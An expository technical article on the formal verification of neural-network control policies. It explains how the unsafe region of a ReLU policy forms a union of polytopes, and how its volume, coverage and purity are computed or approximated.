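# Unsafe regions of a policy as unions of polytopes, and how their volume is estimated

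## Policies, safety properties and the size of an unsafe region

A policy is a function that maps the state of a system to an action. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to earn a reward, the policy is usually a neural network. The network takes the state as a list of numbers, such as distances, angles and speeds, and computes a score for each available action. The system then carries out the action with the highest score. Researchers have built such controllers for aircraft collision avoidance, driving and robot navigation, where a bad action can wreck equipment or kill someone. Testing alone cannot rule out such actions, because the inputs vary continuously and there are infinitely many of them. Formal verification of neural networks therefore works with whole sets of states. The unsafe region is the set of all states in which the policy picks an action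 that a safety rule forbids. Its volume, compared with the volume of all the states under examination, measures how widespread the fault is.

If a policy takes $n$ numbers as input, each state is a point in $n$-dimensional space, called the state space. Volume means length when $n = 1$, area when $n = 2$, and the corresponding measure for larger $n$.

### Stating what counts as unsafe

A safety property pairs a set of states to check, the domain $X$, with a set of unsafe outputs, $Y$. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) gives the example of a robot that steers by lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. The policy $f$ takes in the lidar readings and some features of the goal, and returns three scores: $y_0$ for forward, $y_1$ for left and $y_2$ for right. An obstacle is directly ahead, so the robot must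 not choose forward. Because the sensor is noisy, this rule has to hold in every state close to the nominal one, so $X$ is a box containing every state whose inputs each differ from their nominal values by at most a fixed amount. For example, if the front beam nominally reads 0.50 metres and the noise is at most 0.05 metres (invented numbers), that reading can be anything from 0.45 to 0.55 metres in $X$, and every other input has a similar interval.

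The robot drives forward when $y_0$ is the largest score, so $Y$ consists of the outputs with $y_0 \ge y_1$ and $y_0 \ge y_2$. (The survey prints the opposite condition, $\max(y_1, y_2) > y_0$, in this example, although its own definition makes $Y$ the unsafe outputs. It looks like a slip.) Ties count as unsafe here, which errs on the side of caution. The unsafe region is then

$$U = \{x \in X : f(x) \in Y\}.$$

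Mathematicians call this the preimage of $Y$ under $f$, and some of the literature uses that term. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PREMAP*, use the term "restricted preimage" because only inputs inside the domain count. Other authors call the task of finding $U$ "AllDNN-Verification". Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, note that two groups began working on the same problem independently in 2023 and gave it different names.

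Papers also differ in whether a property describes the safe outputs or the unsafe ones. In *When to Trust AI*, Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023) write a property as a precondition on the input and a postcondition that the output should satisfy, so the unsafe outputs are those that violate the postcondition. For the robot, the safe outputs are harder to compute with, because a safe output satisfies at least one of two linear inequalities (left beats forward, or right does), whereas an unsafe one satisfies two at once.

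In a state that belongs to $U$, the robot has not yet crashed but is about to take a wrong action. The survey by Marzari and colleagues puts collision states in a separate set and treats separately the question of whether any run of the policy, from a given set of starting states, can reach one. Bad choices and collisions can each occur without the other. A robot half a metre from a wall may choose forward, which puts its state in $U$, and then turn at the next step without touching anything. Another robot may scrape a wall on its left while turning left, in a state outside $X$. The volume of $U$ measures bad choices one decision at a time. It does not determine whether a whole trajectory ends in harm, since that also depends on how the surroundings respond to each action.

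### Whether, where and how many

Ordinary verification checks only whether $U$ is empty. A verifier takes $f$, $X$ and $Y$ and searches for a state in $X$ whose output lies in $Y$. If it finds one, it returns it as a counterexample. If it proves that none exists, the property holds on the whole domain.

Now suppose that two robots have different policies, A and B, and that both fail this test. Let the domain have volume 1. Policy A chooses forward only in a sliver of volume 0.00005 near one corner, while policy B does so in a dozen scattered patches with a total volume of 0.3. The verifier returns one counterexample and the verdict "unsafe" for each. These verdicts don't help someone choose between A and B, even though B's unsafe region is 6,000 times larger. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) criticize yes/no tools for this reason in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with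 Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, because the tools' output doesn't distinguish a small violation around the counterexample from many widespread ones. If B's engineers retrain it and shrink its unsafe region a hundredfold, to 0.003, the verdict is still "unsafe".

Counting the unsafe states does separate A from B. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) proposes using the count to rank models that have all failed the yes/no test, to steer training towards fewer violations, and to estimate the probability of an unsafe action. But the count doesn't show where the unsafe states are. Two policies may each fail on 5% of the domain, one in a single corner where the front beam reads shortest and the other in thin streaks throughout. An engineer who wants to block unsafe actions at run time, or to gather new training data where the policy fails, needs the region itself.

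The extra information is harder to compute. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that even the yes/no question is NP-complete, so nobody expects an algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the size of the network. Marzari and colleagues showed in their counting paper that counting is #P-complete. #P is the class of problems that ask how many solutions exist, while NP problems ask whether one exists. Listing the whole region is at least as hard as counting it, because anyone who can list it can also count it.

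Counting also needs something finite to count, and a continuous domain typically contains either no unsafe states or infinitely many. The same paper gets round this by rounding every input to a fixed number of decimals, which turns the domain into a grid. Its authors define the violation rate as the number of unsafe grid points divided by the number of all grid points in the domain. Without the rounding, the same ratio becomes

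$$\text{violation rate} = \frac{\mathrm{vol}(U)}{\mathrm{vol}(X)}.$$

In the toy case, a network has two inputs between 0 and 1. With each input given to two decimal places, there are $101 \times 101 = 10{,}201$ grid points, of which 8,951 are unsafe, a violation rate of 87.7%. On average, almost nine of every ten states drawn uniformly at random from the domain are unsafe.

A violation rate of zero is slightly weaker than a proof that no unsafe state exists. Suppose forward ties for the highest score along one line through a two-dimensional domain and scores below another action everywhere else. Then $U$ is that line, which contains unsafe states but has zero area. The difference rarely matters in practice, but it is a reason to keep the yes/no test even when a volume is available.

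Whether an unsafe region is small enough can also be posed as a yes/no question. Kwiatkowska and Zhang define a quantitative property by a domain, an output set and a proportion $p$. A network satisfies the property if the inputs it maps into the output set make up at least a proportion $p$ of the domain. If the output set is the set of safe outputs and $p = 0.999$, the property requires a violation rate of at most 0.1%.

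### Grading an approximation

Exact unsafe regions take a lot of computation to find, so most methods return an approximation of $U$. It takes several numbers to describe how close the approximation is and whether it includes safe points or misses unsafe ones. For example, suppose the domain is the unit square and the policy is unsafe exactly where $x_1 + x_2 \le 1/2$. Then $U$ is a triangle in the lower left corner with area $1/8$, and the violation rate is 12.5%.

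An inner approximation is a set contained in $U$. The square $[0, 1/4] \times [0, 1/4]$ is one, because its far corner lies on the slanted edge of the triangle. Its area is $1/16$. An outer approximation is a set that contains $U$, such as the square $[0, 1/2] \times [0, 1/2]$, which has area $1/4$. Together, the two squares show that the violation rate is between 6.25% and 25%, without requiring the area of the triangle. Certifying that a policy is rarely wrong requires an outer approximation, because an inner one gives no upper limit on the violation rate.

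Coverage is the volume of $U$ that an approximation captures, divided by the volume of $U$. The inner square covers 50%. An outer approximation always captures all of $U$, so papers instead divide its whole volume by the volume of $U$, which gives a number above 1. In this example it is 2. Zhang and colleagues apply this to a small network that assigns a car to one of four parking lots. For the first lot's region, their inner approximation has a coverage of 0.957 and their outer one 1.092, so the inner one misses about 4% of the region and the outer one is about 9% too large. The volume of $U$ is hard to compute, so Zhang and colleagues estimate it from random points, and their coverage figures therefore have sampling error.

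Some methods return sets that extend slightly outside $U$. For example, the square $[0, 0.3] \times [0, 0.3]$ has area 0.09, but a triangle of area 0.005 at its far corner lies beyond the slanted edge and is safe. Purity is the fraction of a returned set that is unsafe, here $0.085 / 0.09$, or about 94.4%. Coverage should count only the unsafe part of the returned set, as the 2025 paper by Marzari and colleagues defines it, because otherwise a method could raise its coverage by returning more safe states. The square's coverage is therefore $0.085 / 0.125 = 68\%$. Both figures are needed to judge a returned set, since the whole unit square has a coverage of 100% but a purity of 12.5%.

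A method is sound if its claims are always true, with no probability of error. Kwiatkowska and Zhang call a verifier sound if the property holds whenever the verifier returns "true". They call it complete if it never returns "unknown" and its "false" answers are always right too. A method that returns inner approximations is sound if every state in every set it returns is unsafe. The square with side $1/4$ contains only unsafe states, but the one with side 0.3 does not.

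Sound approximations are easy to produce but can be uninformative. The empty set is a sound inner approximation of any region and the whole domain is a sound outer one, but together they only place the violation rate between 0 and 100%. Testing alone is not sound. If the true violation rate is 0.1%, a tester who samples 1,000 random states and declares the policy safe if all of them are safe will miss the fault with probability $0.999^{1000}$, about 37%.

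A weaker guarantee lies between the two. The experiments in the 2025 paper require a purity of at least 99.5% with a confidence of 99.9%. This purity means that up to 0.5% of a box's volume may be safe. The method tests each candidate box on random points, and the confidence means that a box of lower purity passes this test with a probability below 0.1%.

### Two descriptions of a polytope

The triangle is a polytope, a bounded set that finitely many linear inequalities define, and the unsafe region of a network with ReLU units (the commonest kind) is a finite union of such sets. In inequality form a polytope is $P = \{x : Ax \le b\}$, where each row of the matrix $A$, with the matching entry of $b$, cuts off one side of a flat boundary. For the triangle,

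$$A = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad b = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 0 \\ 1/2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A set defined by inequalities can be unbounded. Without the third row, the triangle would be an infinite quadrant. *Verifying Control Invariance of H-Polytopes is coNP-Complete* (2026) gives the usual extra condition for boundedness, that $x = 0$ is the only solution of $Ax \le 0$. The other description lists the corners, which here are $(0,0)$, $(1/2, 0)$ and $(0, 1/2)$. The polytope is their convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the corners with non-negative weights that add up to 1.

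Which form is better depends on the task. To test whether the state $(0.3, 0.1)$ belongs to the triangle, one substitutes it into the three inequalities. With corners, one has to solve for the weights (0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, in the order above), a difference that *Algorithmic Verification of Continuous and Hybrid Systems* (2014) also points out. Intersection is also easier with inequalities, since one only has to combine the rows of both polytopes into one list. Some rows may then be redundant, as $x_1 \le 1$ would be for the triangle. Linear programming, the standard technique for optimising a linear function under linear constraints, can remove them, as in *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023). In corner form, one has to compute the new corners of an intersection. For example, cutting the triangle at $x_1 \le 1/4$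 removes $(1/2, 0)$ and adds $(1/4, 0)$ and $(1/4, 1/4)$.

The bounding box of a polytope, the smallest box around it, is easier to compute from the corners than from the inequalities. Its sides run from the smallest to the largest value of each coordinate among the corners, which gives $[0, 1/2] \times [0, 1/2]$. Zhang and colleagues compute it this way when the domain is a general polytope. Computing it from the inequalities takes two linear programs per input, one to minimise the coordinate and one to maximise it, which is still practical.

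Known algorithms for converting between a polytope's inequalities and its corners take exponential time in the worst case. A box over 20 inputs needs 40 inequalities but has $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ corners. Methods for neural networks therefore tend to store inequalities and avoid corners except in low dimensions.

Mixing the forms can also make a problem harder. Checking whether one polytope lies inside another can be done by linear programming when both are given in the same form, according to *Some Algorithmic Problems in Polytope Theory*. The check is trivial when the inner polytope is given by its corners and the outer one by inequalities, since one only has to test each corner against the inequalities. When the inner polytope is given by inequalities and the outer one by its corners, the problem is coNP-complete even if the inner polytope is a cube, so no polynomial-time algorithm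 exists unless P equals NP.

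## Why the unsafe region of a ReLU policy is a union of polytopes

A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, adds up its weighted inputs and a constant (its bias) to get a number $z$, and outputs $\max(0, z)$. The unit is on and outputs $z$ when $z$ is positive; otherwise it is off and outputs 0. In both states the output is an affine function of the inputs, meaning a weighted sum plus a constant. The switch at zero is the only nonlinear part of the network, so if the on/off state of every unit stays fixed, the network is a chain of affine functions and is therefore affine.

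### A network with two units

Take a policy whose state $(x_1, x_2)$ lies in the unit square $X = [0,1]^2$. It has two ReLU units,

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2),$$

and two actions. Driving forward has the score $y_0 = h_1 + h_2$, and stopping always has the score $y_1 = 1/2$. Suppose that driving forward is forbidden everywhere in the square. With ties counted as unsafe, the unsafe region $U$ consists of the states with $h_1 + h_2 \ge 1/2$.

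The first unit switches on or off along the line $x_1 + x_2 = 1$ and the second along $x_1 = x_2$. These lines are the diagonals of the square, so they cut it into four triangles, and each triangle has its own record of which units are on. Such a record is an activation pattern. In the right-hand triangle both units are on, which gives $y_0 = (x_1 + x_2 - 1) + (x_1 - x_2) = 2x_1 - 1$. There the unsafe condition reduces to $x_1 \ge 3/4$, and it cuts off a trapezoid. The trapezoid's parallel sides have lengths $1/2$ and $1$ and lie $1/4$ apart, so its area is $3/16$. The other triangles work the same way:

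| $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Score $y_0$ | Unsafe where | Corners of the unsafe part | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | $2x_1 - 1$ | $x_1 \ge 3/4$ | $(3/4, 1/4)$, $(1, 0)$, $(1, 1)$, $(3/4, 3/4)$ | $3/16$ |
| on | off | $x_1 + x_2 - 1$ | $x_1 + x_2 \ge 3/2$ | $(1/2, 1)$, $(3/4, 3/4)$, $(1, 1)$ | $1/16$ |
| off | on | $x_1 - x_2$ | $x_1 - x_2 \ge 1/2$ | $(1/2, 0)$, $(1, 0)$, $(3/4, 1/4)$ | $1/16$ |
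| off | off | $0$ | nowhere | none | $0$ |

The three polytopes meet only along edges, which have no area, so the area of their union is the sum of their areas, $5/16$. The square has area 1, so the violation rate is 31.25%.

An exact description of $U$ needs at least three polytopes. Every polytope is convex, so it contains the segment between any two of its points. The states $(1/2, 0)$, $(1/2, 1)$ and $(3/4, 1/2)$ are all unsafe, but the midpoint of each pair is safe. The first two states have a score of exactly $1/2$, and their midpoint $(1/2, 1/2)$ has score 0. The third state's midpoints with the other two, $(5/8, 1/4)$ and $(5/8, 3/4)$, both have score $3/8$. A polytope inside $U$ can therefore contain at most one of these three states.

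### The proof for any ReLU network

For a network with any number of layers, Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, give a short derivation. Choose an activation pattern $a$ and freeze the units accordingly. Let $W^{(\ell)}$ and $b^{(\ell)}$ be the weights and biases of layer $\ell$, and let $D_a^{(\ell)}$ be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit of that layer that is on in $a$ and a 0 for each unit that is off. The values that enter the units of the frozen network are then

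$$z_a^{(1)}(x) = W^{(1)}x + b^{(1)}, \qquad z_a^{(\ell)}(x) = W^{(\ell)} D_a^{(\ell-1)} z_a^{(\ell-1)}(x) + b^{(\ell)}.$$

Every step multiplies by a matrix and adds a constant, so every $z_a^{(\ell)}$ is affine in the state $x$, and so is the output $f_a(x) = M_a x + c_a$.

The frozen network agrees with the real one only in states that produce the pattern $a$. Those are the states where $z_a$ is positive for each unit that is on in $a$, and zero or negative for each unit that is off. For the first layer this is true by definition, because its units receive the state itself. Suppose the inequalities of the first few layers hold. Then these layers output what the frozen network computes, so the next layer receives the same inputs in both networks, and its inequalities also apply to the real units. By induction, $N$ linear inequalities on $x$, one per unit, describe the set of states with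 pattern $a$.

Stargalla and colleagues work through an example network with two layers of three units each. The first layer receives $x_1$, $x_2$ and $-x_2$. In one region, the first two units of each layer are on and the third is off. In the first layer, this requires $x_1 > 0$ and $x_2 > 0$, and the outputs are $x_1$, $x_2$ and 0. The second layer then computes $x_2 - x_1$, $x_2$ and 0, which adds the requirement $x_2 > x_1$. Together, the six units' inequalities define the wedge $0 < x_1 < x_2$, where the network's output is $-x_1$. The edge $x_1 = x_2$ comes from a unit in the second layer, but it is still a straight line in the state space. Outside this wedge, the first layer may have a different on/off pattern, so the same unit's boundary can change direction there.

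It remains to express the unsafe condition in terms of the state. Suppose that the unsafe outputs are those with $Cy \le d$, for a matrix $C$ and a vector $d$. Forets and Schilling (2023), in *The inverse problem for neural networks*, do this by substitution: $C(M_a x + c_a) \le d$ becomes

$$C M_a x \le d - C c_a,$$

which is again a list of linear inequalities. In the two-unit network, forward is at least as good as stopping when $-y_0 + y_1 \le 0$, so $C = (-1 \;\; 1)$ and $d = 0$. With both units on, the output is $(2x_1 - 1,\; 1/2)$, and the formula gives $-2x_1 \le -3/2$, or $x_1 \ge 3/4$ as before.

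The unsafe states with pattern $a$ thus satisfy the inequalities of the domain, of the pattern and of the unsafe condition, all of them linear. If the domain is a polytope, these states form a polytope $U_a$ or the empty set. For the trapezoid the list has $4 + 2 + 1 = 7$ rows, of which three are redundant. One technicality is that the inequality for a unit that is on is strict, while a polytope includes its boundary. Relaxing $>$ to $\ge$ does no harm, because a unit that receives exactly 0 outputs 0 whether one calls it on or off. Every state has some pattern, so

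$$U = \bigcup_a U_a,$$

where $a$ runs over at most $2^N$ patterns.

If the unsafe condition contains an "or", each pattern contributes up to one polytope per alternative, because the preimage of a union is the union of the preimages. For example, if the lidar robot must now go forward, it violates the rule when left or right scores higher than forward, which gives up to two polytopes per pattern. These overlap where both turns score higher than forward, so adding their volumes would count the overlap twice. Adding the row "left does not score higher than forward" to the polytope for right removes the overlap. Zhang and colleagues require the polytopes in their approximations to be disjoint in this sense.

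The domain has to be bounded, or the pieces may be infinite. In an example from Forets and Schilling, two ReLU units receive $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the output set is a diagonal band that contains the origin. Both units output zero when $x_1 \le 0$ and $x_2 \le 0$, so every such state maps to the origin and the preimage includes an entire quadrant. The result predates the popularity of ReLU networks. Forets and Schilling credit it to Frédéric Maire, who worked with piecewise-affine approximations of sigmoid units, the S-shaped units then in common use.

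The argument also works for other piecewise-linear activations, such as leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small factor instead of setting them to zero, and hard tanh, which is flat, then sloped, then flat again. Hanin and Rolnick (2019) prove in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* that the set of states with a given pattern is convex for any such activation. The pattern must then record which linear piece each unit is on, so hard tanh has three possible entries per unit.

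### Polytopes and boxes as descriptions

Running the network is enough to tell whether a single state is unsafe. Checking the state against a list of polytopes also works, with a few dot products per polytope, but the list is mainly useful for questions about whole sets of states. If two policies have unsafe regions $\bigcup_i P_i$ and $\bigcup_j Q_j$, the states in which both fail are the union of the intersections $P_i \cap Q_j$, each of which is a polytope or empty. Intersection can also restrict an unsafe region to the states that a robot meets on a particular route.

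If distance is measured as the largest change in any input, the unsafe state closest to a given safe one can be found by solving one linear program per polytope. From $(1/2, 1/2)$ in the two-unit network, all three programs give a distance of $1/4$. A sensor error of less than $1/4$ in each input therefore can't make the policy drive forward in that state. For questions that combine linear inequalities with "and", "or" and "not", an SMT solver searches for values that satisfy the formula or proves that none exist. VNN-LIB, the standard specification language for verification tools described in the survey by Marzari and colleagues, also uses linear constraints to define the domain and the unsafe outputs.

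Boxes share some of these advantages, and people can read them as simple rules. A box in $n$ dimensions takes $2n$ numbers to store, and its volume is the product of its side lengths. A polytope with $m$ inequalities takes $m(n+1)$ numbers, and each inequality can involve every input. But the preimage of a box under an affine map is not always a box. For example, the set of states where $x_1 + x_2 - 1$ lies between $1/2$ and $1$ is a slanted strip, and no finite union of boxes exactly equals the part of the strip inside the square.

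How much this matters depends on the region. In the two-unit network, the box $[3/4, 1] \times [0, 1]$ lies entirely inside $U$. It has area $1/4$, which is 80% of $U$, and gives the simple rule that the policy is unsafe whenever $x_1 \ge 3/4$. The rest of $U$ consists of two right-angled triangles. The largest box in each triangle fills half of it and leaves two smaller triangles of the same shape, so each further round of boxes halves the missing area. Coverage rises to 90% with 3 boxes, 95% with 7 and 97.5% with 15, but never reaches 100%, whereas three general polytopes describe $U$ exactly. The smallest box that contains $U$ is $[1/2, 1] \times [0, 1]$, which has 1.6 times the area of $U$.

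Boxes fit regions with slanted faces less well in higher dimensions. The counterpart of the right-angled triangle in $n$ dimensions is the set of points with non-negative coordinates that add up to at most 1. The largest box inside it fills $n!/n^n$ of its volume, which is half for $n = 2$, 3.8% for $n = 5$ and 0.04% for $n = 10$. General polytopes don't have this problem, but an exact list can contain too many of them for anyone to read. Marzari and colleagues report in their survey that exact methods often return highly fragmented regions that exhaust the computer's memory and are hard to interpret.

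### Where the result fails

The first step of the argument fails for hidden units with a smooth activation, such as tanh, because fixing an activation pattern does not make them affine. Suppose that a policy has two tanh units and is unsafe where $\tanh(x_1) + \tanh(x_2) \ge 1$. The boundary of the unsafe region is a curve through $(1, 0.243)$, $(0.549, 0.549)$ and $(0.243, 1)$, so finitely many polytopes can only approximate the region. Maire replaced each smooth unit with a piecewise-affine one, which gives the exact region of a slightly different network. A sound alternative is to use linear lower and upper bounds on each unit, which give an inner and an outer approximation of the original region. Zhang and colleagues note that their method extends to other activations in this way.

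If a smooth activation is applied only at the output, the unsafe region can still be a union of polytopes. *An Analytical Approach to Compute the Exact Preimage of Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Nancy, Maillet and Barbier, 2022) points out that an invertible output activation can be undone. For example, if a policy is unsafe when $\tanh(y) \ge 0.5$, the equivalent condition is $y \ge 0.549$. Many policies end in a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. The largest score gets the largest probability, so "forward is the most likely action" is still a linear condition on the scores. "Forward has a probability of at least 0.9" is linear when there are two actions, because it means that forward's score leads by at least $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$. With three actions it becomes $e^{y_1 - y_0} + e^{y_2 - y_0} \le 1/9$, where $y_0$ is forward's score, and the boundary is curved. Transformers apply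 softmax inside the network, in their attention layers, where it is harder to undo. The survey by Marzari and colleagues lists them among the open problems for this reason.

Curved conditions cause the same problem even when every unit is a ReLU. A safety property might cover the disc of positions within one metre of a person, or forbid steering commands with $y_0^2 + y_1^2 \ge 1$. Engineers can approximate the curved region with a polygon inside it or around it. A regular octagon inside the disc covers 90% of its area, and one around it is 5% too large. Adding sides reduces both errors but requires more inequalities.

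Properties about what happens several steps later also depend on the dynamics, the rule by which the state changes after each action. The states that lead to harm within $k$ steps still form a union of polytopes if the harmful states do and if the next state is an affine function of the current state for each action, or a ReLU network has learned the dynamics. The union can contain very many polytopes, because a policy with $N$ units runs $k$ times and can go through up to $2^{kN}$ combinations of activation patterns, not counting any units in the learned model. Real dynamics are often nonlinear. For example, a robot that moves a distance $v$ at heading $\theta$ changes its position by $v\cos\theta$ and $v\sin\theta$, so the regions have curved boundaries. The usual remedy is to over-approximate the reachable states at each step, but Marzari and colleagues warn that the excess grows with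 the number of steps.

Another approach is to train a second network as a safety certificate, a function of the state whose properties guarantee safety over time, and then check that the learned function has those properties. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) treats this check as a preimage problem, so a union of polytopes represents or approximates a preimage under the certificate network instead of the policy.

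### How many pieces there can be

With $N$ units there are $2^N$ conceivable patterns, but most of them usually impose contradictory constraints, so no input produces them. In a six-unit example from Stargalla and colleagues, only seven of the 64 patterns occur, and two of those occur only on sets with zero area. The network computes only three different affine functions on the other five regions, so the count also depends on whether one counts patterns or functions. Stargalla and colleagues found six different definitions of a "linear region" in the literature, and the number of patterns that occur is always the largest of the six counts. When the unsafe condition has no "or", each pattern contributes at most one polytope to $U$, so this number is also an upper bound on the number of polytopes in the union.

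Geometry gives better ceilings than $2^N$ when the network has few inputs. A single layer of $n$ units cuts the state space along $n$ hyperplanes (lines if there are two inputs, planes if there are three). By a theorem of Thomas Zaslavsky from 1975, $n$ hyperplanes divide $d$-dimensional space into at most $\sum_{j=0}^{d} \binom{n}{j}$ regions. For two lines in a plane that is $1 + 2 + 1 = 4$, the number of triangles in the two-unit network. Within each region of the earlier layers, the units of the next layer again act like hyperplanes, so one can multiply the counts. Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam (2017), in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, quote the resulting bound from Guido Montúfar,

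$$\prod_{\ell=1}^{L} \sum_{j=0}^{d_\ell} \binom{n_\ell}{j}, \qquad d_\ell = \min(n_0, n_1, \dots, n_\ell),$$

for $n_0$ inputs and $L$ layers with $n_1, \dots, n_L$ units. The parking network of Zhang and colleagues has two inputs and two hidden layers of ten units. The trivial ceiling for it is $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$. Montúfar's bound is $(1 + 10 + 45)^2 = 3{,}136$.

Serra and colleagues tighten this bound by tracking how many units are on. When few units in a layer are on, the layer maps the state into few dimensions, which limits how many parts later layers can cut it into. The order of the layers therefore matters. Consider a network with 22 units whose inputs are the 784 pixels of an image from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. With 20 units in the first layer and 2 in the second, their formula allows 4,194,281 regions, 23 fewer than $2^{22}$. With 2 units in the first layer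 and 20 in the second, it allows 254. They also trained networks with 22 units, counted the regions exactly, and found a similar asymmetry.

Some networks reach these worst cases. For networks with one input variable, Serra and colleagues prove that the maximum number of linear regions is exactly $\prod_\ell (n_\ell + 1)$ if every layer has at least three units. Ten layers of three units can cut the input line into $4^{10}$ regions, more than a million, while one layer of 30 units can cut it into only 31.

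Such networks need very particular weights, and training doesn't seem to find them. Hanin and Rolnick prove an upper bound on the average number of patterns per unit of volume in networks with random weights, under conditions on the gradients and biases. The bound does not grow exponentially with depth, and their heuristic for the total is about

$$\frac{N^{n_0}}{n_0!}$$

when there are many more units than inputs. That gives only about 200 for the parking network. They tested the estimate with three layers of 32 units and two inputs, where it predicts $96^2/2 = 4{,}608$ regions, and the untrained networks had about that many. The researchers then trained the networks to memorise random labels for random points, a task that should reward extra regions. The count changed by no more than a small constant factor. For trained networks this is experimental evidence only, as training could in principle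 break the conditions of the theorem.

The estimate is manageable for policies with two or three inputs but less so for those with more, because the number of inputs is the exponent. For 300 units and five inputs, it gives about 20 billion patterns. Stargalla and colleagues prove that counting a given network's regions exactly is #P-hard even with a single hidden layer, under all six definitions of a region. Serra and Ramalingam (2018), in *Empirical Bounds on Linear Regions of Deep Rectifier Networks*, instead sample the patterns of a trained network to get a lower bound that holds with high probability. Sampling is considerably faster than exact counting and gives values of a similar order of magnitude.

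## Computing every polytope exactly

A program can find the whole unsafe region of a small network exactly. It can carry the unsafe outputs back through the layers, which gives a list of polytopes, or it can cut the domain into smaller and smaller boxes until each is entirely safe or entirely unsafe, which gives a count. Both methods take rapidly more time as networks grow.

### Backwards through the layers

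Matoba and Fleuret, in *Exact Preimages of Neural Network Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2020), start from a set of outputs and invert one layer at a time. Forets and Schilling describe nearly the same procedure. An affine layer needs only the substitution that earlier expressed the unsafe condition in terms of the state. A ReLU layer takes more work, because it maps every negative number to 0. The procedure therefore splits the values that enter the layer by their signs. If the outputs $h$ of its $n$ units must satisfy $Ch \le d$, the values $z$ that enter the units must lie in

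$$\bigcup_{s \in \{0,1\}^n} \{z : C D_s z \le d,\;\; z_i \ge 0 \text{ if } s_i = 1,\;\; z_i \le 0 \text{ if } s_i = 0\},$$

where $D_s$ is the diagonal matrix with $s$ on its diagonal. Each of the $2^n$ pieces is a list of linear inequalities, and a linear program determines whether any point satisfies them all. The procedure drops the empty pieces, carries the others back through the next affine layer, and repeats this until it reaches the state.

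In the two-unit network, forward has the score $h_1 + h_2$ and stopping has $1/2$, so inverting the output layer gives the half-plane $h_1 + h_2 \ge 1/2$. The values that enter the units are $z_1 = x_1 + x_2 - 1$ and $z_2 = x_1 - x_2$. Splitting by sign and then substituting for $z$ gives:

| Signs | Unsafe condition on $z$ | Resulting conditions on the state |
|---|---|---|
| $z_1 \ge 0$, $z_2 \ge 0$ | $z_1 + z_2 \ge 1/2$ | $x_1 + x_2 \ge 1$, $x_1 \ge x_2$, $x_1 \ge 3/4$ |
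| $z_1 \ge 0$, $z_2 \le 0$ | $z_1 \ge 1/2$ | $x_1 + x_2 \ge 3/2$, $x_1 \le x_2$ |
| $z_1 \le 0$, $z_2 \ge 0$ | $z_2 \ge 1/2$ | $x_1 + x_2 \le 1$, $x_1 - x_2 \ge 1/2$ |
| $z_1 \le 0$, $z_2 \le 0$ | $0 \ge 1/2$ | none, the piece is empty |

The three remaining pieces are unbounded. Intersecting them with the unit square gives the trapezoid and the two triangles that make up the unsafe region.

Working backwards saves computation when a piece is empty near the output, because the earlier layers then need no splitting for it. Forets and Schilling trained a network with two layers of three units to approximate $x^2/20$, and proved that its output is always positive. The output is $1.92h_1 + 1.01h_2 + 0.83h_3 + 0.33$, where the $h_i$ come from the last hidden layer and cannot be negative. All eight sign combinations of that layer are therefore empty for outputs of zero or less, so the proof does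 not need the first layer. They also computed which inputs give an output between 100 and 105, and found two intervals, from −80.9 to −77.4 and from 68.5 to 71.5. The true parabola takes those values near ±45, so the network extrapolates badly. Random tests in the training range, −20 to 20, would have missed both intervals.

The procedure can keep a piece for a long time even if the network produces none of the values in it. Suppose that stopping had the score $3/2$ in the two-unit network. The first three sign combinations would still give non-empty sets of $z$, and the procedure would carry all three back to the state. There they would become the conditions $x_1 \ge 5/4$, $x_1 + x_2 \ge 5/2$ and $x_1 - x_2 \ge 3/2$, which no state in the square satisfies. In a deep network, each such piece may split many times before it is found to be empty. Forets and Schilling discuss combining the backward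 pass with a forward computation of the values that the domain can produce, as one remedy. They also report that most pieces are empty in networks with wide layers, and a program that tries every sign combination still has to process each of them.

Matoba and Fleuret wanted exact regions because the alternative at the time was a grid. Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer had divided the state space into cells and verified each one separately to find out whether an aircraft that follows a policy can ever come too close to another. If a cell straddles the boundary between two actions, the analysis has to allow for both, so it includes states that the aircraft can't reach. These errors can build up from step to step. With three inputs and 40 intervals per input, at least 5.1% of the cells straddle a boundary. With 200 intervals the figure is 1.0%, but the grid has 8 million cells instead of 64,000.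 The share falls roughly as $2/g$ for $g$ intervals per input, because a boundary is a surface and a finer grid only makes the layer of cells around it thinner.

Matoba and Fleuret shrank the network to make the exact computation feasible. Julian and Kochenderfer had used five layers of 25 units to match the correct advice in 97 to 98% of cases. Matoba and Fleuret trained their network to predict the best action directly instead of a value for each action, and used the left-right symmetry of the problem to halve the data. With these changes, one layer of 24 units was more than 97% accurate. For the published map of the five actions, they used 16 units, with about 96% accuracy, and fixed the angle between the aircraft, which leaves two inputs. Each unit then contributes one line in the input plane, and 16 lines divide a plane into at most $1 + 16 + 120 = 137$ regions, few enough to compute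 exactly.

### Halving boxes

The exact counting procedure by Marzari and colleagues calls an ordinary verifier twice for each box, once to look for an unsafe state and once to look for a safe one, and doesn't compute any activation patterns itself. A box with no unsafe state contributes nothing, and a box with no safe state counts entirely as unsafe. The procedure halves any other box and treats both halves in the same way. The count is the total size of the unsafe boxes. Any sound and complete verifier will do, but an incomplete one may make the count too high.

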